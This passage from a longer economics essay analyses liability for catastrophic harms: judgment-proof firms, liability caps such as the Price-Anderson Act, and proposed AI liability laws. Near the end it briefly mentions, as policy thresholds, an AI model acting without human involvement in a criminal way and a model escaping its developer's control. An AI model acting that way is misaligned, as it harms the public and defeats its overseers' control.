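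Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much care would be worthwhile for society as a whole. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. In his main case, the chance of extinction after ten years is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million, in line with American government practice, and gives no weight to future generations.

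Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This spending is so high because avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in roughly the other third, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

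The model's weakest input is how much risk each dollar removes, which Jones assumes and nobody has measured. But in the model, larger benefits from AI justify spending more to reduce its risks. If AI made the rest of a person's life worth $15 million instead of $10 million, the best level of spending would rise from 15.8 to 20.2 per cent of GDP, because people would have more to protect.

### Liability caps as a subsidy

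Some people defend limits on liability as a deliberate subsidy to useful technology. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that American law shields makers of COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and internet services from many lawsuits. Software companies have mostly escaped liability as well, and the essay credits software with much of the country's recent growth.

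These examples don't show that the shields caused the success, since the technologies might have flourished anyway. Galasso and Luo (2022) provide better evidence. Gans reports that they found a 35 per cent fall in patenting of medical implants after a possible extension of product liability. Fear of lawsuits can evidently discourage invention. Whether society lost by it depends on how much good and how much harm the missing implants would have done.

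A cap works as a subsidy only if the expected loss it removes from the firm roughly matches the spillover. But the size of this subsidy depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose three technologies each have a spillover of $40 million per unit and a cap of $10 billion. As in the worked example, each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident.

| Harm if there is an accident | Subsidy from the cap, per unit |
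|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 |
| $50 billion | $40 million |
| $500 billion | $490 million |

The cap gives the right subsidy only in the middle row. The safest technology gets no subsidy, although it benefits outsiders just as much. In the last row, a firm with the same profits as before would build 9 units when it should build none.

Unlike a grant, a liability cap needs no budget and doesn't require officials to choose which projects deserve help. But accident victims bear the losses above the cap unless the government compensates them, and a cap set above what the firm could pay anyway doesn't help the firm.

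The argument also holds only if something other than liability makes firms take care. Hyperdimensional accepts that liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. In one compromise the essay describes, AI developers would accept a safety regulator in return for firm limits on their liability. This resembles the third policy in the earlier table, which achieves most of the possible gain if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

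## Firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause

Even where the law sets no limit on liability, a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the firm in the worked example owns $10 billion, has no insurance, and is strictly liable for an accident that would cause $50 billion in harm. It bears one fifth of the expected loss, so it builds 9 units, although 5 would be best for society.

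The firm also turns down precautions that are worth their cost. It could spend $15 million on a backup system that lowers the chance of an accident from 0.9 to 0.8 per cent. The system would reduce the total expected loss by $50 million but the firm's own expected loss by only $10 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. The system would be worth buying for the firm only if it had more than $15 billion to lose.

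The conclusion about scale has largely held up in later research, but the conclusion about care depends on details such as where the money for safety comes from.

### Care under strict liability and negligence

In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem, a firm has assets y, which are smaller than the harm h. The efficient level of care is still x\*, which minimises x + p(x)h. Each further bit of care achieves less than the last, and at x\* one more dollar's worth reduces the expected harm by exactly a dollar:

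−p′(x\*)h = 1.

A risk-neutral firm under strict liability can lose at most y, so it stops sooner, where −p′(x)y = 1.

In Shavell's Proposition 1, a firm with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. Above a certain level of assets, it takes some care, and that care rises steadily with its assets. Under negligence, with due care set at x\*, the poorest firms take the same care as they would under strict liability, but at some level of assets below the harm, h, a firm's care jumps to x\*.

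The earlier example shows why. An accident costs 100, and spending 3 on care lowers its probability from 15 to 10 per cent. Under strict liability, care saves a firm 5 per cent of its assets on average, so the firm takes care only if it has more than 60. Under negligence, a firm that takes care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Care therefore saves it 15 per cent of its assets on average, so it takes care if it has more than 20. Summers (1983) had reached the same conclusion about negligence in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, using a model without insurance.

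Although negligence has this advantage, it also encourages the firm to expand. If the courts required the backup system in the worked example, the firm would install it, because spending $15 million would free it from an expected bill of $90 million. It would then owe nothing for accidents, so it would build 10 units instead of 9. The tenth unit adds back all the risk that the backup system removes, so the chance of an accident is still 0.9 per cent. Welfare falls from $45 million to $35 million, because the backup system costs $15 million and the extra unit adds only $5 million of profit.

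The advantage may also disappear in a real court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a negligent firm can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken due care. The backup system would prevent only one accident in nine. If the firm had to pay only for the accidents the system would have prevented, leaving it out would cost the firm $10 million in expected damages, and the firm would still not install it, as under strict liability. The firm would also build 10 units, since it would pay nothing for the other accidents, and welfare would fall to zero.

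### When care uses up the firm's own money

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, as when a driver watches the road. Most industrial safety costs money, and a firm that has spent money on safety has less left to pay damages. Shavell acknowledged this effect and said that Summers had overlooked it, but he considered it unimportant. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that it can lead a firm with too few assets to take too much care rather than too little.

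If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it would lose whatever money it had left. A dollar that it has already spent on care is no longer there to lose. With probability p the dollar would have gone anyway, so it really costs the firm only 1 − p. In the simplified version by Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, the firm minimises x + p(x)(y − x) and stops where

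−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x).

The left side is what another dollar of care saves the firm, which is less than it saves society because the firm has less than h to lose. The right side is what that dollar costs the firm, which is also less than the true cost. The firm takes too little care if the gap in savings is larger than the gap in costs, and too much if it is smaller.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm and has a 50 per cent chance of happening. For $11 million, a firm could lower the chance to 40 per cent. This would prevent only $10 million of expected harm, so the precaution isn't worth its cost. A firm with $90 million would buy it anyway. It would spend $11 million and have a 40 per cent chance of losing its remaining $79 million, for an expected total loss of $42.6 million, compared with $45 million without the precaution. The firm would be $2.4 million better off on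 average, but the victims would be $3.4 million worse off, because the firm would have less left to pay them after an accident.

A firm with $60 million would refuse the same precaution because it has too little to lose. A firm with $200 million would also refuse, because it would have to pay for all the harm and the precaution would cost more than it saved. As assets grow, care rises above the efficient level and then falls back to it. Making a firm richer can do harm, as Friehe and Tabbach (2014) also found in a model where firms choose both care that costs money and care that costs effort.

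The effect also complicates the choice between liability rules. Miceli and Segerson found that a negligence rule still produces efficient care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. But MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) found that firms take more care under strict liability when care costs money. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, negligent firms in MacMinn's model do not pay for accidents that would have happened even without their negligence.

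### Why excessive care is probably rare

The example depended on a 50 per cent chance of an accident. When accidents are rare, the subsidy to care almost disappears. In the worked example, it would cover about $120,000 of the $15 million backup system. A firm would then buy the system if it had at least $14.88 billion to lose, instead of $15 billion, so the firm with $10 billion still wouldn't buy it.

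van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, show how narrow the range is. In their version of Beard's argument, a firm takes too much care only if the amount it stands to lose is less than h but at least (1 − p)h. For a $50 billion accident with a probability of 0.8 per cent, this means between $49.6 billion and $50 billion.

They also doubt that well-run firms would fall into this range. Beard's firm keeps spare money that accident victims can claim, but its shareholders would do better to take that money as dividends as soon as the firm earned it. Every dollar spent on care would then reduce dividends by a dollar, so shareholders would bear the full cost of care and the firm would take too little of it, as in Shavell's model. Beard's result also depends on the firm fixing its level of care for some period. An annual accident risk of 1 per cent is about 0.02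 per cent a week, so a firm that reconsidered its safety spending every week would receive almost no subsidy.

Real firms keep cash, for example to pay for growth, so the subsidy need not be zero. But van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, concluded that firms take excessive care only under quite specific assumptions, and that even then the excess is probably too small to matter.

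The firm's scale is too large whether care takes money or effort. A strictly liable firm could always take the efficient level of care, at a cost of x\*, and expect to pay at most p(x\*)h in damages. Its cheapest option therefore never costs it more than the activity costs society, and costs it less if an accident would bankrupt it. In the example, the firm that took too much care expected to pay $42.6 million for an activity that cost society at least $50 million. If the activity earned $45 million, the firm would go ahead when it should not. Beard found that a firm's expected cost always rises with its assets, so a dangerous activity is always cheaper for a poorer firm than for a richer one.

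### Preventing accidents and limiting their damage

So far, care has meant lowering the chance of an accident, as radar does on a ship. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, reduce the harm when an accident happens. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) found in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that this difference matters a great deal for a firm with limited assets.

Suppose the firm in the worked example could pay $15 million for a containment building that would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $20 billion. With a 0.9 per cent chance of an accident, this would lower the expected harm by $270 million. But an accident would cost the firm its $10 billion either way, so the building would save it nothing. The subsidy to care doesn't make the building worth buying, because it covers only a small part of the cost and the firm would get nothing in return for paying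 the rest. In all of Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's models, a firm that an accident would bankrupt spends nothing on precautions that only limit damage.

A firm may refuse such a precaution even if it could pay for the smaller accident in full. A firm with $21 billion would expect to lose $189 million without a containment building. With the building, it would spend $15 million and expect to pay $180 million in damages, for a total of $195 million. It therefore leaves the building out, and an accident would bankrupt it. It would choose the building only if it had more than about $21.7 billion.

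A firm that has given up on limiting the damage from accidents has more to lose from each one, so it may do more than is efficient to prevent them. This can happen even if precautions take only effort, not money. Such a firm can have an impressive record of avoiding accidents but be badly prepared when one eventually happens.

Some precautions, such as driving more slowly, make an accident both less likely and less severe. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a firm can take too much of this kind of care only if, at the efficient level, another dollar spent on it reduces the harm from an accident by less than a dollar.

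These results mean the share borne, s, can be a misleading measure of a firm's incentives. A firm with $10 billion pays for all of a $5 billion accident, a fifth of a $50 billion accident and a fiftieth of a $500 billion one. It has good reason to prevent small accidents and some reason to prevent large ones, but no reason to stop a large accident from becoming larger.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan contrast this with a firm that can pay in full but that victims often fail to identify or sue. If victims succeed one time in five, s is again 0.2. But this firm would save a fifth of any reduction in harm. The containment building would save it $54 million, so the firm would build one. The two firms take the same care only in the simplest model, in which care takes effort rather than money and lowers the chance of an accident but not the harm it causes.

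### Borrowing in order to have less to lose

In the models above, a firm's assets are fixed, but owners can reduce what an accident would cost them. Miceli and Segerson show that a firm may spend heavily on care partly so that too little money is left for victims to think a lawsuit worthwhile. Borrowing is usually a better way to put money out of victims' reach, because the owners keep the money.

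Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, begin with New York, where accidents involving taxis and hired cars rose by 41 per cent in the 1990s and many victims who won in court could not collect their damages. A taxi owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so much against their medallions that little remained for a victim to seize. Owners of large fleets also divided their taxis among many small companies with two or three medallions each, so that an accident in one taxi did not put the other companies' medallions at risk.

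Che and Spier illustrate the incentives with an example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn another $200 from the taxi. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Effort that costs the entrepreneur the equivalent of $18 would reduce the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 per cent. This would prevent $100 of expected harm, so the effort is worthwhile.

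| Amount borrowed | Who is first in line after an accident? | Owner's loss in an accident | Owner's gain from care | Does the owner take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | The lender | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| $300 | The victims | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| $500 | The lender | $0 | $0 | No |

The second row shows that, for a fixed amount of borrowing, the owner takes less care when victims are paid before the lender. A lender who might not be repaid charges interest of about 11 per cent. This reduces the profit the owner keeps if all goes well, so the owner has less to lose in an accident.

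But the owner also chooses how much to borrow. In the third row, the owner borrows against the $200 of future earnings as well, and spends the money at once. The lender is certain of repayment and charges no interest. Compared with the first row, the owner gains $38 on average. The victims lose $120, because accidents become twice as likely and the firm has nothing left to pay them.

In Che and Spier's general model, a firm that faces no restrictions borrows against everything it will earn and takes no care, even if it could have repaid its original loan and paid for the worst possible accident. The owner receives every extra dollar borrowed immediately, and after a serious accident the repayment comes out of money that the victims would otherwise have received.

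The firm in the worked example could do the same by borrowing $8 billion, pledging its assets to the lender and paying the money to its shareholders. It would then have only $2 billion to lose, so s, its share of the loss, would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. It would build 9.8 units, and the backup system would save it only $2 million. Its owners would gain about $75 million on average, while welfare would fall from $45 million to about $10 million.

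Few real firms would go as far as the model predicts. Che and Spier assume that the lender knows exactly what the firm will earn and that the owner can take money out at no cost. They acknowledge that heavy debt has other drawbacks, such as giving the owner less reason to look after the firm's assets. Still, the model shows that even a large firm can have little to lose.

### Owners who want the firm to survive

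If an accident closes a profitable firm, its owners lose the profits they expected to earn in later years as well as the firm's existing assets, which gives them more reason to be careful. Banking economists call the present value of those expected profits *franchise value*. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, argue that it makes banks less willing to take risks and so makes a supervisor's job easier.

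In the worked example, suppose an accident would cost the owners $20 billion of future profits as well as the firm's $10 billion of assets. They would then weigh a loss of $30 billion, so the firm would install the backup system, which would now save them $30 million, and build 7 units instead of 9. If rivals would earn the lost profits instead, society would not lose them, and the best scale would still be 5 units. The owners would choose that scale if $40 billion of future profits were at stake, and they would be too cautious if the amount were larger.

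The survival motive can therefore overturn the conclusion about scale, although the way a firm pays for care could not. It also works for rare disasters if future profits are large enough. Managers may strengthen it, since many of them have more to lose from a failure than diversified shareholders do. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan argue in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (1997) that managers' dislike of risk may offset some of the risk-taking that owners would prefer.

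However, franchise value gives owners no reason to make a ruinous accident smaller. Owners who would lose $30 billion in a $50 billion accident would lose the same $30 billion in a $500 billion one, so they would still refuse to pay for the containment building.

Competition also reduces franchise value by driving down future profits. In the model in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000), a bank invests prudently only if it has enough future profit to lose. When banks compete freely for deposits, they pay savers more and earn less, so gambling becomes more attractive.

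Less competition would make firms more careful, but it would also raise prices. Van 't Veld and colleagues model firms whose owners stand to lose the firm's market value, so a firm that can charge high prices has more to lose and takes more care. They prove that this never solves the whole problem, because a firm valuable enough to pay for the worst accident must be charging more than the best price for society.

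The motive to avoid ruin is weakest in firms already in trouble. If debts and bad results have reduced the owners' stake to $100 million, a 1 per cent chance of ruin costs them only $1 million on average. They may then take a risky bet that could rescue the firm, because creditors and accident victims would bear most of the loss if the bet failed. Economists call this a gamble for resurrection. *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking* (1999), a Bank of England working paper, describes banks that build up capital as insurance against being closed down and whose appetite for risk changes abruptly at a certain level of capital. A firm's good safety record in profitable years may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave after heavy losses.

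Owners can also turn future profits into cash today. Che and Spier describe "Bowie bonds", named after the singer David Bowie, who sold investors the future income from his existing albums. Companies have raised money in the same way against franchise fees and the income from oil and gas reserves. Once a firm has sold its future income and paid the proceeds to its owners, an accident can no longer take that income from them, so they have less reason to care whether the firm survives.

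## Limits on liability set by law

Lawmakers sometimes limit what a firm owes, even when it could pay more. Under a liability cap of $10 billion, a firm with $30 billion in assets that caused a $50 billion accident would pay $10 billion and keep the other $20 billion.

A cap differs from insolvency, because an insolvent firm owes the whole $50 billion and victims can take everything it has. It also differs from immunity, which frees a firm from paying anything for certain kinds of harm. Some laws and bills instead set a threshold for government action, a level of danger at which officials may, for example, block a product. Such a threshold doesn't settle who pays after an accident. These distinctions are easy to confuse in American debates about AI, where $1 billion of damage is the point at which one proposal would grant immunity, another would impose strict liability, and a third would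 let the government block a model.

### How a cap changes the share borne

Suppose a firm has assets A and faces a liability cap C, and an accident would do harm h. Without insurance, the firm pays the smallest of A, C and h, so s is that amount divided by h. If the law makes the firm insure up to the cap, and the insurer charges for the risk of each unit, the firm's own assets no longer affect s. The table applies this to the worked example, in which h is $50 billion and the best scale is 5 units.

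| Firm's assets | Rule | Share borne (s) | Units built | Welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | No cap | 0.6 | 7 | 105 |
| $30 billion | $10 billion cap | 0.2 | 9 | 45 |
| $5 billion | No cap | 0.1 | 9.5 | 24 |
| $5 billion | $10 billion cap | 0.1 | 9.5 | 24 |
| $5 billion | $10 billion cap, with compulsory insurance up to the cap | 0.2 | 9 | 45 |

The cap does harm when the firm is rich but makes no difference when it is poor. The improvement in the last row comes from the insurance. That insurance may still need a cap, because no insurer will sell unlimited cover and a law requiring it would effectively ban the technology.

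The improvement also depends on how the insurer sets its price. In the last row, the premium rises by $10 million with each unit the firm builds. If the insurer charged a flat fee, building another unit would not raise the premium, so the firm would build 10 units, which is worse than having no insurance.

A cap can also weaken the restraint that owners show because they want to keep the firm in business. The owners described earlier, with $10 billion of assets and $20 billion of future profits, built 7 units because an accident would take both. Under a $5 billion cap, they could pay the victims and stay in business, unless the accident closed the firm for some other reason. They would then stand to lose only $5 billion, so they would build 9.5 units. A cap set at half of the firm's assets can therefore cut the owners' potential loss by five sixths, because it also protects their future profits.

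### The Price-Anderson Act

The best-known cap is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to risk unlimited claims. Congress has extended it several times, most recently in 2024, and it now covers reactors licensed up to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, explains what would happen after an accident at a large reactor:

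1. **The reactor's owner takes on the liability.** Owners must accept responsibility for all damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation they also give up most of their legal defences, so the rule comes close to strict liability.
2. **The plant's own insurance pays first.** Each site must carry $500 million of cover, the most that private insurers will sell.
3. **The owners of all the large reactors pay next.** They share any damage above $500 million equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. There are 95 reactors in the scheme, so this layer holds about $15 billion.
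4. **Payments stop at a ceiling.** A surcharge of 5 per cent can raise each reactor's payment to $165.9 million, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that.
5. **Congress decides about the rest.** It can vote to compensate victims further, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The amounts were the same in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. No owner has to pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in a year for any one accident, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years. Owners must show every year that they could raise the money, for instance with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an owner fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf and then has a claim on all the owner's property. These rules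 block the tactic Che and Spier described, in which owners borrow until victims have nothing left to seize, but only for the first $158 million.

No American accident has required payments from the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the most expensive American accident so far, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the law would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion.

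After a $50 billion accident at one reactor, the industry as a whole would pay about a third of the damage. The reactor's owner, if it had no others, would pay at most $166 million, or a third of 1 per cent of the damage. The owner of a single reactor on the other side of the country would pay the same, despite having no part in the accident. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, criticises the act because sharing the cost among all owners leaves none of them with a financial reason to consider the particular dangers of its own plant or location.

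That goes a little too far, because the owner of the failed reactor would also lose a very valuable plant, and the $1.06 billion of insurance that the NRC requires for stabilising and decontaminating the site might not cover everything. Shared costs also give owners a reason to inspect one another. But these losses would be much the same whether the off-site harm came to $20 billion or $200 billion, so the owner, like an insolvent firm, gains nothing by keeping a very large accident from growing.

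The rules for small reactors create another distortion. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million in shared payments instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from these payments. A plant with six of the 77-megawatt reactors designed by the American company NuScale would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would cover further damage up to the total liability limit of $560 million. A smaller reactor can probably do less harm, but the possible harm doesn't drop sharply at 100 megawatts as the liability does.

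Companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy have even more protection. The department covers their entire liability, so they bear none of the public's losses. It relies instead on fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for people who knowingly break the rules.

### How much the nuclear cap is worth

Economists have tried to estimate what reactor owners would pay for insurance if there were no cap on liability. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred what insurers expected to pay on the first $160 million of cover from the premium for that layer, and took the probability of the worst accident from a published NRC estimate. They used both figures to fit a curve linking the size of an accident to its probability, then used the curve to calculate the expected loss above the cap.

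Ten years later Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, reported much lower figures from the same method.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year, with a $560 million cap | With a $7 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |

The difference comes from how Dubin and Rothwell interpreted the insurance policy. Insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell took the policy to cover only accidents that did less than $160 million of harm in total. Because part of the premium pays for the first $160 million of larger accidents, less is left to pay for smaller ones. A curve that accounts for this implies fewer accidents for the same premium, and so a smaller expected loss above the cap.

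Heyes and Liston-Heyes also studied a reactor at Darlington in Ontario, where Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. Experts disagreed widely about the worst possible accident, so the analysis covered ten scenarios, with damage between C$1 billion and C$100 billion and a yearly probability of either one in a million or one in 100,000. The operator's share of the expected loss ranged from about a sixth in the mildest scenario to less than a thousandth in the most severe. The yearly subsidy from the cap ranged from C$0.7 million to C$208 million.

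This is one of the few attempts to measure s for a real plant, and the estimate is very low. But overinvestment depends on the size of the loss that the firm escapes, (1 − s)L′(q), which is small when the expected loss is small, even if the firm escapes most of it. In six of the ten scenarios the subsidy was worth less than 1 Canadian cent per kilowatt-hour. A 1992 study estimated that Ontario's coal plants did 3.5 cents of harm to outsiders per kilowatt-hour. If coal plants don't pay for that harm either, removing the nuclear cap alone could push utilities towards a dirtier fuel.

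In the policy magazine Regulation (2002), Heyes later called both sets of American figures unreliable at best, because the method assumes that insurers know the true risk and price it correctly. He thought insurers were as ignorant as everyone else. He guessed that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, far above the $2.3 million he had published.

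The industry's behaviour also suggests that the cap is worth more than $2.3 million a year. An executive at a Canadian utility said in 1994 that it would not have built its Point Lepreau plant without a liability cap, and the American industry still regards Price-Anderson as a condition for building new reactors. One explanation is that the subsidy is larger than estimated. Another is that the estimate assumes insurers would sell the extra cover at a reasonable price. If they wouldn't, owners without a cap would face a small chance of ruin and might pay far more than the expected loss to avoid it.

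Supporters of the act think it is better for victims than ordinary liability. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Rothwell himself argued in 2002 that without the act a utility would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its value, leaving victims with less than the act provides. This is a good argument for the shared payments when owners have less than $16 billion, but it doesn't justify freeing richer owners from liability above the ceiling. If the government wants more nuclear power, Heyes would prefer that it give the industry cash, which wouldn't weaken the incentive to run plants safely.

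### Oil spills and rocket launches

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore well operator's liability for spill damage at $75 million but set no limit on its liability for clean-up costs. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the largest in American history, BP told a court that it would waive the cap (Claims Journal, 2010). Under pressure from the Obama administration, BP also set up a $20 billion compensation fund.

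The cap might not have protected BP anyway, because it doesn't apply to gross negligence, which a federal judge found in September 2014. A year later BP agreed to a civil settlement of $14.9 billion, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator. An oil company that foresees this sort of pressure will expect its share of the loss to exceed the cap.

It would be unwise to count on other firms paying above the cap, as BP did after the 2010 Gulf oil spill. BP was rich enough to pay, and the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* raised the question for lawmakers of what would have happened if it had refused. A federal trust fund, financed mostly by a tax on oil, covers costs above the cap but pays no more than $1 billion for any one spill. Congress has left the cap in place. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, or BOEM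 (2023), raised it to $167.8 million, the most it could adjust the cap for inflation without a new law.

Congress limited the liability of rocket launch companies only for losses within a certain range. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that a launch is reasonably likely to cause, and the company must insure against that amount, up to $500 million. If Congress approves the money, the government may pay claims above the insurance, up to a limit that began at $1.5 billion and rises with inflation. The company is liable for any losses above that limit.

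The required insurance depends on how dangerous each launch is, which gives launch companies a reason to choose safer rockets and flight paths. Companies also become liable again for the very worst accidents, although many could not pay for one.

### A nuclear-style cap for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear liability system to frontier AI developers. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Developers would face strict but limited liability and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning that nobody else in the chain of suppliers and users would owe anything.

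Trout accepts that a cap on liability seems to encourage carelessness, but points out that a firm's wealth already limits what it can pay. Lawmakers could set the cap well above that amount and require firms to carry insurance up to the cap. The last row of the earlier table shows the same arrangement on a much smaller scale. Insurance would also help with overconfidence. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, and they would have to pay the insurer's premium even if they didn't believe in the risk.

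Trout also argues that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity. If developers already operate on too large a scale, this isn't a good reason for a cap, because society needs them to do less. The argument is stronger when combined with another of his, that frontier AI may bring large benefits to outsiders, which could justify a subsidy.

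A cap of $200 billion would still be very demanding, because developers would pay for all of a $50 billion accident and two fifths of a $500 billion one. A firm with the profits in the worked example would then expect to pay $200 million for each unit that risked the $500 billion accident. No unit could earn that much, so the firm would rightly build nothing.

The main doubt is whether anyone would provide the insurance. Private insurers will sell a nuclear site $500 million of coverage, which is 0.25% of $200 billion. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity and proposes that the government cover strictly uninsurable risks. He also expects insurers to study the dangers, inspect developers and lobby for better regulation.

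Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much less optimistic. They point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers had little data, relied on questionnaires and often set premiums by a client's revenue or industry instead of its security, so clients gained little by becoming safer. In the worked example, such a premium would resemble the flat fee that led the firm to build 10 units. Trout would reply that inspection works better when insurance is compulsory and insurers don't compete, as in nuclear power. But engineers also understand nuclear technology well. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Politico that experts broadly agree on how to prevent nuclear accidents, so the government can cover the largest losses and regulate the plants strictly, but that they have no such agreement about AI (remarks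 repeated by the trade news site PPC Land, 2026).

### State bills: immunity, fines and unlimited liability

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would go much further than a cap. According to PPC Land, it would free a frontier AI developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

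Under this conditional immunity, a developer could owe less for doing more damage. A developer whose model did $900 million of damage could owe all of it under ordinary law, while one whose model did $1.1 billion could owe nothing. Under a cap of $1 billion, the second developer would pay the first $1 billion. In the worked example, every accident is far above the threshold, so with the immunity s would be zero and the firm would build 10 units.

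OpenAI supported SB 3444. A member of its global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety, and a spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill would mostly let developers write their own rules, whereas a regulator would oversee safety under the compromise that Hyperdimensional describes. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set the bar "very low" because proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported a different bill on safety plans and incident reports.

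By mid-April OpenAI was describing its aim differently, telling Politico that it would work with states, including Illinois, towards a consistent safety framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York. Cunningham said the final bill was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability.

SB 53, the California law that OpenAI mentioned, dates from September 2025 and requires large AI companies to report on the risks of their models and on their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The limit doesn't apply to what victims can claim in court. The fine is a negligible deterrent, since $1 million is 0.002 per cent of the harm from a $50 billion accident. Schwarcz and Wolff still prefer this law to one built on liability, because the reports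 would give regulators and insurers data they lack.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants the opposite of the Illinois bill. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) presents a model bill that any state could adopt. Its thresholds are nearly the same as those in the Illinois bill, 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, but it adds serious injury to 500 people and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A frontier AI developer would be strictly liable, with no cap, for harm above these thresholds.

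Tsalidis's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would let victims collect the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

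These rules would raise s to 1 for a developer that could pay for any accident. But the bill doesn't require insurance, and passive investors would owe nothing. A firm with $5 billion would still bear only a tenth of a $50 billion loss, unless another developer of the same model also had money. Tsalidis argues that no victim, customer or insurer could absorb such a loss. If so, many developers couldn't either, and even unlimited liability wouldn't make them pay all of it. Trout's system would work better for smaller developers, and this bill for the richest ones.

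### Washington in autumn 2026

Anthropic's proposal to Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would regulate AI models before an accident occurs. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could stop the release of a model that might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such dangers to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge.

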